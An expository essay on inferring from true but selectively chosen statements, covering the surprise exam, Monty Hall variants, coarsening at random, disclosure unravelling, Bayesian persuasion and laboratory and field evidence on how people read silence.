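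The surprise examination may be a longer example of the same thing. *A Constructive Epistemic Logic with Public Announcement (Non-Predetermined Possibilities)* (2013) gives a version in which a teacher announces that there will be exactly one exam, on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, and that the students will not know the day in advance. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday evening. With Friday ruled out, it can't be on Thursday, because they would know by Wednesday evening. The same argument rules out Wednesday, so they conclude that there can be no such exam. The teacher gives it on Wednesday, and they are surprised.

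According to *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox*, there is no agreement on how to formulate the problem properly. The logician Jelle Gerbrandy says the mistake is to assume that announcements are in general successful. On his view, the students can rule out Friday but no other day. When the teacher spoke, a Thursday exam would have surprised them, because on Wednesday evening they would still have been unsure between Thursday and Friday. Once they have ruled out Friday, a Thursday exam would no longer surprise them, but there could still be one. The announcement would then have stopped being true, like the sentence about the coin. A Wednesday exam would surprise them whether or not they had ruled out Friday.

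Alexandru Baltag argues that the students should revise their trust in the teacher when they reach the contradiction. Once they no longer fully believe her, she can surprise them. This is a natural reaction to an ordinary teacher, but students who know for certain that she is truthful can't react this way.

Philosophers widely expect a solution to allow that a surprise exam is possible and that the students are still surprised after the announcement. *The Surprise Examination Paradox in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2010) rejects both accounts because, it argues, Baltag and his colleague Sonja Smets can't accept the first condition and Gerbrandy can't accommodate the second. The objection to Gerbrandy is strongest if the exam is on Thursday, when the students in his account would expect it. But even then, the teacher has kept her word if she promised only something that was true when she spoke.

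Others look for the fault in the word "surprise". *Resolution of the Surprise Exam Paradox* (2014) argues that the students count an exam as unsurprising if they can prove on the day that it must take place that day, even if they could have proved the same about another day. By that standard, the Wednesday exam was no surprise either. *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) considers a reading on which the teacher promises that the students won't be able to prove the date from her announcement. The announcement then refers to itself and is a contradiction, although according to the paper, this reading may not capture what the teacher means by knowing. If the reading were right, a truthful teacher could never make the announcement, and students who knew she was truthful could conclude that she had meant something else.

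## A quiz host who picks which true thing to reveal

The islanders could ignore the visitor's reasons for speaking. But in the Monty Hall problem, the host's true statement doesn't settle the listener's question, and the answer depends on how the host chose that statement.

A contestant on a game show faces three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats, and the car is equally likely to be behind each door. She picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3 to show her a goat, then asks whether she wants to switch to door 2. By opening the door, he has truthfully told her that the car isn't behind it.

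Steve Selvin posed the puzzle in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant later made it famous in her column in *Parade* magazine. According to Grünwald and Halpern, it reportedly drew more response than any of her other columns. The naive answer is that doors 1 and 2 are now equally likely, so switching makes no difference. The usual reply is that the contestant's first pick had only a one in three chance of being right, so switching wins two times in three. Both arguments leave out how the host decides which door to open and whether he had to open one.

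### A host who has to open a door

Suppose the rules require the host to open one of the other two doors and show a goat. He must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and door 2 if it is behind door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either, and q is the probability that he opens door 3.

He can therefore come to open door 3 in two ways. The car is behind door 1 and he chooses door 3, which has a probability of q/3, or the car is behind door 2, which has a probability of 1/3. Bayes' rule gives

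P(car behind 1 | he opens 3) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

If he chooses at random, q is 1/2 and the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/3. If he always opens door 3 when he can, q is 1 and that probability is 1/2, which is the naive answer. If he opens door 3 only when he must, q is 0 and the car is certainly behind door 2.

Splitting the likelihood ratio into a content factor and a selection factor gives the same result. A goat is certain to be behind door 3 if the car is behind door 1, and has an even chance of being there otherwise, so the content factor is 2. This raises the odds on door 1 from 1:2 to 1:1, where the naive contestant stops. The host opens door 3 with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with certainty if it is behind door 2, so the selection factor is q.

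She doesn't need to know q to decide well. Door 1 never has more than an even chance, so switching never lowers her chance of winning. Over many games, switching wins two times in three whatever q is, because it wins whenever her first pick was wrong.

### A host who may leave the doors shut

Nothing in the contestant's experience shows that the host had to open a door. He may do it only in some games. Let a be the probability that he opens door 3 if the car is behind door 1, and b the probability that he opens it if the car is behind door 2. Then

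P(car behind 1 | he opens 3) = a / (a + b)

A hostile host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car, hoping to lure her away from it. A helpful host does so only when her first pick is wrong. The last column of the table applies if the host offers a switch only after opening a door and the contestant always accepts.

| Host | a | b | Chance that the car is behind door 1 after he opens door 3 | Share of games she wins |
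|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must open a door, chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Must open a door, opens 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Must open a door, avoids 3 if he can | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Tosses a coin to decide whether to open one, then chooses at random | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Hostile | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Helpful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door in every row, but the chance that she has already picked the car ranges from 0 to 1. The coin-tossing host leaves it at one third because his coin toss doesn't depend on where the car is, so it halves both a and b and cancels out.

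Her best policy also depends on whether the host has to open a door. If he does, always switching wins two games in three. If he may decline, always switching could lose every game, while always sticking still wins one in three.

### The jailer's answer

Prisoner a has the same problem when he asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that he can't learn anything about himself from the answer, since at least one of b and c is certain to die. But if he updates naively, his chance of dying falls from two thirds to one half whichever name he hears. That can't be right, because if both answers would justify the same relief, he would be justified in feeling it before he asked.

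Prisoner a's fate corresponds to door 1, and a reprieve to the car. Let r be the probability that the jailer names b when he could truthfully name either b or c. If he names b, the chance that a will be spared is r/(1 + r). If he names c, it is (1 − r)/(2 − r). When r is 1/2, both chances are one third, so a was right that he would learn nothing. For the jailer who hates to name c, r is 1, so hearing him name b raises a's chance to one half.

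Like the host, a jailer who may refuse to answer can produce any result. If he names somebody only when he knows that prisoner a will be spared, a can conclude from either name that he will live. The jailer could also name somebody only when he knows that a will die, in which case a can conclude the opposite.

### When the selection rule doesn't matter

Naive updating is sometimes correct, and the condition for it has a name, coarsening at random. It comes from statistics, where Heitjan and Rubin presented it in 1991. The idea is that the world is in some definite state, and a process then reveals a coarser description of it, such as "the car is behind door 1 or door 2". Naive updating is correct exactly when the speaker was equally likely to make the statement in every possible world where it is true. In symbols, for a statement U and possible worlds w and w′,

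P(speaker says U | w) = P(speaker says U | w′) for all w and w′ in which U is true

The condition ignores worlds with a prior probability of zero. Let k be the probability of the speaker saying U, which is the same in all the remaining worlds where U is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of one of these worlds, w, after the utterance is P(w) × k divided by P(U) × k. The k cancels and leaves P(w)/P(U), which is the probability of w given only that U is true. So the speaker may be talkative or nearly silent, as long as he is equally likely to say U in all of these worlds. If he is more likely to say U in some of them, those worlds become more probable than naive updating would make them.

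A host who has to open a door cannot meet this condition for both door 2 and door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3, so the condition requires him to always open door 3 when the car is behind door 1 as well. But if the car is behind door 3, he always opens door 2, so the condition also requires him to always open door 2 when the car is behind door 1, and he can open only one of them.

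Grünwald and Halpern show that this happens well beyond game shows. Suppose a speaker has two possible statements, always makes one that is true, and sometimes makes each. If both might be true at once, but might not be, the condition fails for at least one of them. With three or more possible statements, it can hold, but only in special cases. It is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only when no two of the statements could be true together, so a listener has no such guarantee when an oracle chooses among truths.

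The listener can sometimes ensure that naive updating is correct by choosing the question. Suppose the contestant asks, "Is the car behind door 3?", and the host has to answer yes or no. The two answers can't both be true, so when he says no, she can update naively and give doors 1 and 2 equal chances. She has learned the same fact as before, but this time the host didn't select it. She may also pick her question at random from a list. Grünwald and Halpern describe a similar procedure in which an experimenter chooses a sensor without regard to the state of the world and then reads it. The guarantee fails if the host may refuse to answer, because he might refuse more often in some worlds than in others.

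In one special case, close to the original puzzle, the contestant hasn't picked a door and the host opens one of the two goat doors at random. Each remaining door then has an even chance of hiding the car, because the host was equally likely to open the door he did whichever of them hides it. In the usual game, he can't open door 1 because the contestant picked it, so these likelihoods are no longer equal.

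Statisticians face the same difficulty when patients drop out of a drug trial. If the drug works as well on those who leave as on those who stay, the researchers can ignore the missing results. But Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged the effect on the dropouts to be very different.

A record of the speaker's statements can't settle whether coarsening at random holds. Suppose the contestant knows only that the host opened door 3 in 60 per cent of past games and door 2 in the rest. Those figures fit the condition if the car was always behind door 1. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, when the possibilities are finite, there is always some explanation of the record that satisfies the condition. Grünwald and Halpern reply that this explanation may have to give zero probability to possibilities the listener had taken seriously, such as the car being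 behind door 2. To estimate the host's rule, the contestant would have to find out where the car was in each game.

### Reporting a range

If the listener doesn't know the rule and can't assume coarsening at random, she could ignore the statement. Grünwald and Halpern note that people often do this informally, and that in many situations it works better than naive updating. But when the speaker is truthful, ignoring the statement also means ignoring a known fact. The contestant would still give door 3 a one in three chance of hiding the car, even though the host has opened it and revealed a goat.

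De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, accept what the speaker says but assume nothing about the rule for choosing what to say. Their conservative updating applies Bayes' theorem under every rule the speaker might be following and gives the lowest and highest results. The chance that the car is behind door 1 is between 0 and 1/2 if the host has to open a door, and between 0 and 1 if the host may decline.

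One of their examples has no speaker. A disease affects one person in a hundred and a test detects it perfectly, but a patient's result is missing. Naive updating gives her a 99 per cent chance of being healthy. But if only positive results go missing, she certainly has the disease, and if only negative ones do, she certainly doesn't. A doctor who doesn't know how results go missing can't narrow her probability of having the disease from the full range of 0 to 1 without investigating.

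Any assumption about the rule gives an answer inside the range, so learning more about the speaker can narrow the range but never contradict it.

The first drawback is indecision. De Cooman and Zaffalon count one action as strictly better than another only if she would pay something to get it instead, which requires a higher expected value under every rule the host might follow. If the host has to open a door, switching is better for every q except 1, where it makes no difference. They therefore conclude that she should remain undecided, although she would switch for any payment, however small. That seems too cautious, since switching might improve her chances and can't worsen them. If the host may decline to open a door, she loses even this slight preference, and her indecision is easier to defend.

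The second drawback is more serious for anyone listening to an oracle. When the speaker would not have been forced to make the statement in any possible world, conservative updating discards nearly everything the listener knew beforehand. Suppose the producers put the car behind door 1 in 98 shows out of 100, and behind doors 2 and 3 in one show each. The contestant picks door 1, and a host who may decline to open a door opens door 3. The probability that the car is behind door 1 still ranges from 0 to 1, because he might open doors only when the contestant is wrong.

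If an oracle is free to stay silent, all its statements have this effect. The traveller at the fork may have excellent evidence that landslides on the north road happen once in a century. When the oracle remarks that the bridge is sound, conservative updating widens her probability of a landslide from that small value to the whole range between 0 and 1. She would have been better able to choose a road if she had never met the oracle.

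### Planning for the worst host

*Robust Probability Updating* recommends a single set of probabilities instead of a range. It treats the problem as a game in which the host chooses his rule to make the contestant's probabilities as inaccurate as possible, and she chooses her probabilities to keep that inaccuracy as low as possible. One standard penalty for inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability she gave each door and the truth (1 for the car, 0 for a goat), squares the differences and adds them up.

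If the host has to open a door, the worst-case answer is one third for the contestant's own door and two thirds for the other. Her penalty is 8/9 if the car is behind her door and 2/9 if it isn't, so it averages 4/9 over many games, whatever q is. A naive contestant who says one half for each door gets a penalty of 1/2 every time. The worst-case answer therefore has a lower average penalty than the naive one against every host who has to open a door, even one who always opens door 3 when he can.

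The paper's other main example uses a fair die. A speaker rolls it out of sight and truthfully reports either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". The listener hears the first report and wants the probability of a 3. Naive updating gives 1/4. If the speaker tosses a coin whenever both reports are true, 6,000 rolls should produce about 3,000 reports of the lower set, and about 500 of those rolls will be 3s, so the probability is 1/6. If she knows nothing about how he chooses, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1/3. Under a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the probability she assigned to the true result approaches zero, the answer that does best in the worst case is also 1/6. It hedges between a speaker who always gives the lower set when he has a choice and one who never does.

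This caution can increase the contestant's penalty when the host isn't an adversary. If she knew that he always opened door 3 when he could, she could reduce her average penalty from 4/9 to 1/3. The paper leaves open how much worst-case updating loses in general against a host who means no harm. It also notes that few real speakers try to be as uninformative as possible. For example, a newspaper wants to sell copies, and a company wants to look good.

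The answer can also depend on the penalty. Suppose one of the two doors she didn't pick is replaced by two narrow doors, each with a one in six chance of hiding the car, and the host must open either the remaining full-sized door or both narrow ones. Under the logarithmic penalty, the worst-case probability for her own door is one third either way. Under the Brier score, it is about 38 per cent if he opens the narrow doors and 28 per cent if he opens the full-sized one. A probability is supposed to sum up what she believes, so it is awkward if it depends on how she will be scored. The two penalties always agree when each possible statement leaves only two possibilities or when each rules out exactly one, which is why the original puzzle avoids the problem.

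The problem is harder if the host may stay silent. The paper's theorems imply that the worst he can do is never open a door, since that leaves the contestant with all three possibilities. If he does open door 3, she only needs to avoid a larger penalty than she could have faced had he stayed silent. She can do this by giving door 1 any probability from one third to two thirds under the logarithmic penalty, or from about 42 to 58 per cent under the Brier score. Both ranges include probabilities above and below one half, so worst-case updating no longer determines whether she should switch.

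### A prior on the rule

A Bayesian might say that both methods overstate the difficulty. The contestant doesn't know the host's rule, but she can assign probabilities to the possible rules, just as she did to the possible locations of the car.

This works well for a host who has to open a door. Only the average value of q matters, so she doesn't need a detailed prior. If she has no reason to think that he prefers door 3 to door 2, the average is 1/2 and her own door has a one in three chance of winning. This is also the worst-case answer. *Robust Probability Updating* notes that its results amount to recommending a particular prior on the host's rule, which Bayesians would be tempted to adopt anyway in simple cases such as this one.

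The argument here depends on the symmetry between doors 2 and 3, and there is no similar symmetry between a hostile host and a helpful one. Suppose one contestant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the host is hostile, a 10 per cent chance that he is helpful and a 10 per cent chance that he always opens a door, choosing at random when he can. After he opens door 3, she should give door 1 a 69 per cent chance and stick. Another contestant who swaps the first two figures should give door 1 a 10 per cent chance and switch. Both have seen the same thing, and they choose differently only because they made different assumptions about the host's motives.

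If the contestant starts out thinking the host equally likely to be hostile or helpful, then once he opens a door, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is one third, not one half. A helpful host opens a door in two games out of three and a hostile one in only one out of three, so an open door is evidence that he is helpful. She should stick with door 1 only if she started out thinking him more than twice as likely to be hostile as helpful.

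Someone might also have to invent the prior after hearing the statement. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the case of Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region divided equally into Blue and Red territory. She radios her headquarters, which can't be sure where she is but tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular half of it. Before the call, she could hardly have listed everything headquarters might say, let alone estimated how probable each message was in each place. If she estimates these probabilities afterwards, she may find it hard not to choose ones that suit the conclusion she already favours.

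De Cooman and Zaffalon object that when a listener has no real basis for a choice, a precise probability only hides the fact that the choice is arbitrary. But the contestant still has to stick or switch, even if the two options are called incomparable. A prior also lets her learn from past shows. If she has watched for months and seen where the car was each time, she can estimate how often the host opens a door when the first pick is right and how often when it is wrong.

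The prior is therefore a better guide than the conservative range when symmetry or experience supports it, and the range shows how much the answer depends on the prior. The range from 0 to 1 includes the answers of people certain that the host is hostile and people certain that he is helpful, and the contestant may have good reason to reject both. She can try the priors she finds reasonable, and should switch if they all favour switching. If they disagree, she needs to know more about the host, starting with what he stands to gain.

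## A seller who cannot lie but may stay silent

The contestant couldn't tell what an opened door meant because she didn't know what the host wanted. A buyer usually knows that a seller wants a high price. If she also knows that he can't lie, she can draw conclusions even from his silence.

Suppose a seller has one item whose quality is a whole number from 1 to 10. The seller knows the number, but the buyer at first thinks all ten are equally likely. The seller can prove the quality, perhaps with a certificate, or stay silent, but he can't claim a quality the item doesn't have. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects.

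If the buyer learned nothing from silence, she would pay a silent seller 5.5, the average of the ten possible qualities. But a seller with an item of quality 6 or more would then do better to prove it, so only sellers with items of quality 1 to 5 would stay silent. The average of those is 3, and once the buyer pays a silent seller only 3, sellers with items of quality 4 and 5 will want to prove their quality too.

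| Price of silence | Sellers who gain by proving their quality | Sellers still silent | Average quality of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the end, only the seller of quality 1 has no reason to speak, so the buyer pays a silent seller 1. This process is called unravelling, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. The islanders had to wait for nights to pass, but the buyer and seller can work through all four rounds in their heads before the seller decides whether to speak.

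The buyer learns everything even though the seller would hide anything that lowered the price.

### What both of them have to know

The argument works only if the seller can't lie, knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants a high price. These facts must also be common knowledge, or at least the buyer and seller must each know that the other knows them, to enough levels. A seller of quality 2 speaks only if he expects the buyer to have worked out that a seller of quality 3 would have spoken. Doubts about what the buyer has worked out can stop the chain, as similar doubts did on the island.

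If the seller could lie, every seller would claim a quality of 10. The buyer would ignore the claim and pay 5.5.

Suppose instead that proof costs the seller 2. When buyers pay silent sellers 5.5, only sellers of quality 8 to 10 gain by paying for proof. Once they do, the price paid to silent sellers falls to 4, then to 3.5 as sellers of quality 7 also prove their quality, and to 3 after those of quality 6 do. It stops there because a seller of quality 5 would have 3 left after paying for proof, the same as he gets by staying silent. Half of all sellers therefore stay silent. Sellers may also be deterred if proving that a product works means revealing how it works.

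If the buyer doesn't know whether the seller wants the price to go up or down, she can't tell which quality is worst for him, so she doesn't know what to assume when he is silent.

### A seller who might not know

In 1985, Ronald Dye removed the assumption that the seller is informed. Suppose that half of sellers don't know the quality of what they are selling. They can't prove the quality or their ignorance of it, since an informed seller who hid his certificate would look the same.

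A silent seller may now be ignorant or hiding something. Ignorant sellers have items worth 5.5 on average. If informed sellers of quality 1 to 4 also stay silent, their items are worth 2.5 on average, and the buyer should pay

(1/2 × 5.5 + 1/2 × 4/10 × 2.5) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 4/10) = 3.25 / 0.7 ≈ 4.64

At that price, an informed seller gains by proving quality 5 but not by proving quality 4. Informed sellers of quality 1 to 4 therefore stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who don't know their quality.

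The seller of an item of quality 3 now always stays silent, while the seller of an item of quality 8 stays silent only when ignorant of its quality, which is half the time. By Bayes' rule, silence therefore doubles the odds of 3 against 8. When every seller was informed, silence ruled out 8 altogether.

The price depends on how common ignorance is.

| Share of sellers who don't know the quality | Price of silence | Informed sellers who stay silent |
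|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Quality 1 |
| 1% | 1.41 | Quality 1 |
| 10% | 2.93 | Quality 1 and 2 |
| 50% | 4.64 | Quality 1 to 4 |
| 90% | 5.37 | Quality 1 to 5 |

If only one seller in a hundred doesn't know his product's quality, silence is still strong evidence that the quality is low. But a seller of quality 1 would like the buyer to think such ignorance is common, which gives him the same motive as the spy who waits before using his intelligence.

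The buyer breaks even on average in every row, because the price she pays silent sellers equals the average quality of their items. The concealers gain at the expense of the ignorant sellers. When half of all sellers are ignorant, both groups receive 4.64 per item, but the ignorant sellers' items are worth 5.5 on average and the concealers' items 2.5. Likewise, an oracle that is silent because it has nothing to say will attract some undeserved suspicion.

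### Vague truths

So far the seller has had to prove the item's exact quality or say nothing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Zhang 2022) studies sellers whose statements may be vague but never false. For example, a seller with an item of quality 8 may say "at least 6".

A sceptical buyer can deal with vague statements by assuming the lowest quality they allow. She pays 6 for "at least 6", so a seller with a better product has a reason to be more precise. She treats silence as the vaguest statement and assumes the lowest quality of all, so she again ends up learning the quality of every product. As Zhang recounts, Milgrom showed that this is the only possible outcome when the buyer can buy any fraction of the product, because every small improvement in her opinion then benefits the seller.

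The argument that every seller will prove his quality can fail when the buyer has to buy whole units. Suppose the price is fixed, and she buys one unit if she expects a quality of 7 or more and none otherwise. Let every seller of quality 4 to 10 say "at least 4". The average of those seven qualities is 7, so she buys. The seller of quality 10 could prove his quality, but he would gain nothing because she already buys from him. Sellers of quality 1 to 3 can't truthfully say "at least 4". Seven sellers in ten make a sale, compared with four in ten if every seller had proved his quality.

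The buyer correctly believes that the average quality is 7. But if she instead read "at least 4" as exactly 4, she would refuse to buy, the good sellers would learn to say "at least 7", and only they would sell. That reading would also be correct once sellers had adjusted to it. The same truthful sentence can therefore support two different conclusions, each correct among people who expect it.

The sellers of quality 4 to 6 depend on the better ones having no reason to prove that they are better. Suppose the buyer would take two units if she expected a quality of at least 9. Sellers of quality 9 and 10 would then prove that their quality is that high. The remaining sellers who say "at least 4" would have an average quality of 6, so she would stop buying from them. Those of quality 6, 7 and 8 could still make a sale by saying "at least 6", but those of quality 4 and 5 couldn't. Zhang finds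 more generally that the vague schemes that would serve the seller best survive only if no seller would rather prove his exact quality.

### The prosecutor

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the best-known example of persuasion by a truthful speaker in 2011. In it, a prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least one half. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, the judge sees that choice, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

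If the prosecutor runs no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30 per cent. He gets the most convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

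The judge knows all this. She knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, and convicting them is still no worse than acquitting them, given what she has been told. Her beliefs are also right on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent in 60 cases out of 100 and at zero in the other 40, and

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

which is the true share of guilty defendants. No investigation could make this average come out differently. By the rules of probability, the beliefs of a listener who knows the selection rule, weighted by how often she holds each of them, must average to what she believed at the start. A speaker can spread her beliefs out, but he can't shift their average. He can shift how often she convicts, because she acts on a threshold, and the prosecutor designs the investigation so that her belief reaches the threshold as often as possible and never exceeds it.

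Although she is right on average, listening to the truthful prosecutor doesn't reduce the number of errors she makes. If she acquitted everybody, she would be wrong about the 30 guilty defendants. With the prosecutor's help, she is wrong about 30 innocent ones instead.

She could do better with a stricter policy. If she could commit beforehand to convicting only when the chance of guilt is at least 75 per cent, the prosecutor would have to cut the number of innocent people he incriminates from 30 to 10, and her errors would fall to 10 in 100. If she insisted on certainty, his best choice would be a perfect investigation. But he has to believe she will keep to her policy. If he expects her to relent when a defendant is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, he will bring her such defendants.

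The prosecutor's success also depends on committing to an investigation before he knows who is guilty. Suppose instead that he knew the truth about each defendant and could either prove it or stay silent. He would prove guilt whenever he could, the judge would take silence to mean innocence, and she would convict only the guilty 30 per cent. Being unable to lie forces him to reveal everything in this case, whereas committing to an investigation beforehand lets him reveal much less while being just as truthful.

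Commitments like this are common. A school may adopt a grading policy before it knows how its pupils will do, and a firm may adopt an accounting standard before it knows its results. A school that gives an A to its best pupils and some of its average ones uses the prosecutor's method on employers.

### Tests that nobody hears about

The judge knew she was seeing the result of the only investigation. Suppose a company tests a drug. A drug that works passes a trial 80 per cent of the time, and a worthless one passes by luck 5 per cent of the time. If the company ran one trial and would have reported the result either way, a pass is 16 times as likely for a drug that works as for a worthless one. If it privately ran 20 trials and would report any single pass, a worthless drug had a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one, so the same truthful report is only about 1.6 times as likely for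 a drug that works.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study the prosecutor's method when the speaker can withhold some results. The speaker publicly commits to one test, and everyone sees its result. He may then run more tests in private, up to a limit only he knows, and disclose only the results he likes. He can't fake a result.

The limit must be secret. If everyone knew that the seller could run exactly three more tests, he could run three that were bound to be uninformative and disclose them all. The listener would then know that he could not be hiding another.

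In a drug version of their main example, doctors prescribe nothing if the chance that the drug works is below one third, two doses if it is between one third and two thirds, and three doses if it is higher. The chance starts out below one third. With full commitment, the company would design a public trial that left doctors' estimate at exactly one third as often as possible and at zero otherwise. But suppose the company has an even chance of also being able to run one private trial. If it can, it will run a conclusive one and publish the result only if the drug works, since that raises sales from two doses to three.

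Doctors who understand this will wonder why they haven't heard of a second trial. If the drug works, the company stays quiet half the time, because it couldn't run a second trial. If the drug doesn't work, it always stays quiet. Silence after the public trial therefore lowers the chance that the drug works from one third to one fifth, and the doctors prescribe nothing. Like the ignorant sellers in Dye's model, a company that couldn't run a second trial loses sales along with one that hid its result.

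Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the speaker couldn't gain by revealing any of the facts that the belief leaves open. The doctors' belief that the drug has a one-third chance of being good is not credible, because a company with a good drug would gain by proving it. When the best public test produces a belief that isn't credible, and the listener is sufficiently unsure how many more tests the speaker could have run, the speaker can't do as well as he would with full commitment.

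The prosecutor can still get his 60 per cent in at least one stable pattern of behaviour, whatever the judge suspects about his ability to investigate further. An incriminating result already gets him a conviction, so more evidence could only hurt him, and a defendant the investigation has cleared is certainly innocent, so no further evidence could help the prosecutor.

There can be other stable patterns. If the listener thinks the speaker might have been able to run any number of extra tests, there is one in which he reveals everything in the public test, because she would otherwise suspect the worst. If she is nearly sure of one particular limit on those tests, there is one in which he does almost as well as he would with full commitment. Both conditions can hold at once, so a listener can't tell from the theory alone whether suspicion has forced the speaker to be open.

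Dai and colleagues are motivated by the example of drug companies, which register some trials in advance and run others after a drug has been approved. The law requires companies to report those later trials too, but they sometimes delay or conceal the results. Merck, for example, was slow to release data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. In a 2020 count they quote, only 41 per cent of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. Because so many reports are late, a missing one is weak evidence about any particular drug, since the sponsor may be hiding a bad result or may be behind with its paperwork.

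### How people read silence

All these arguments assume that listeners reason correctly about what a speaker would have done. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers acted consistently with their stated beliefs, but those beliefs were too favourable to senders who had disclosed nothing.

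The senders' behaviour makes sense given such receivers. If the buyer always paid silent sellers 3, those of quality 1 to 3 would have no reason to speak. Their average quality is 2, so she would overpay them by 1 on average.

She would probably notice if she learned the quality after each purchase. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism where receivers did not get repeated feedback, so their result doesn't rule out that people can learn to read silence. But someone who consults an oracle may never find out what it could have told her, and then she would have no feedback to learn from.

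Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested both unravelling and the prosecutor's method on 384 students at New York University. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned two dollars for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned two dollars whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a plan for which message to send for each colour. He then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. The computer ignored his change and used the announced plan 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Senders in some groups could send any message, while those in the others could only name the true colour or send a blank.

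The theory predicts that when the announced plan rarely counts, senders who can't lie will name every red ball, and receivers will take a blank to mean blue, as in unravelling. When the plan always counts, it predicts that senders will send a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. Because the sender is bound to keep quiet about red balls too, a blank is no longer bad news and means an even chance of red. If the receiver guesses red when the odds are even, the sender wins two times in three.

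To measure how much a sender revealed, the researchers correlated the ball's colour with the guess a perfect reasoner would make after his message. A correlation of 1 means he revealed the colour completely, and 0 means he revealed nothing useful.

| How often the announced plan counts | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who can't lie, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders who can't lie, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
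| Senders who can lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders who can lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who couldn't lie less informative. The same people also behaved differently before and after they saw the ball. In the groups that couldn't lie and whose plans counted 80 per cent of the time, the announced plans scored 0.83 and the revised ones 0.99, because many senders who had planned to keep quiet about a red ball named it when it came up.

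The effect on truthful senders was a fall of 0.13, much smaller than the 0.50 the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that a ban on lying would make no difference when the plan always counted, yet truthful senders scored 0.77 and the others 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no power to commit. Such a sender names every red ball if he can't lie, and claims that every ball is red if he can. The scores are calculated as if receivers reasoned perfectly, so receivers' errors can't explain the gap directly. With the receivers' real guesses, truthful senders scored 0.68 and the others 0.22.

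This result is more encouraging for someone listening to people than for someone listening to an oracle. The rule against lying led senders to reveal more than the theory predicted, but the extra information came from senders who did not use their best plan. An oracle that could work out its best plan would presumably use it. The receivers also had advantages that an oracle's listener may lack. They knew what the sender wanted, saw his announced plan and how often it would count, and learned the true colour after every round. With only two colours, they needed one step of reasoning to interpret a blank, whereas the buyer in the opening example needs four.

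Shoppers seldom have this much help, and Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies in which unravelling failed for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades. In the study of labels, published in 2000, Alan Mathios examined sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Until then, manufacturers could choose whether to state the fat content, and they had a cheap and believable way to do so. All the low-fat dressings carried a label, but most of the others didn't, and the unlabelled ones varied widely in fat content. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the makers of moderately fatty dressings would have wanted to label theirs.

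When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales. Shoppers evidently hadn't worked out from the missing labels which dressings were the fattiest. They may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the silence, or they may not have noticed that they could infer anything from it.

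## An adviser who cannot lie and whose aims are unknown

The shopper could assume that the makers of a salad dressing wanted to sell it, but the traveller at the fork doesn't know whether the oracle wants her to take the north road or avoid it. That uncertainty alone can stop the unravelling.

Suppose an adviser knows a share's value minus its market price, which is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 dollars. The listener thinks all five figures are equally likely. The adviser can only prove the true figure or stay silent. It may be a promoter, which wants her estimate as high as possible, perhaps because it owns the share, or a detractor, which wants her estimate as low as possible, perhaps because it hopes to buy. She thinks the two types are equally likely, whatever the share is worth, and the adviser knows she thinks so.

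Suppose she leaves her estimate at 0 when she hears nothing. A promoter will then prove the figure if it is 1 or 2 and hide it if it is −2 or −1. A detractor will do the opposite. Neither cares whether a figure of 0 is proved or hidden. The hidden figures are −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally likely, and their average is 0, so 0 is the right estimate after silence.

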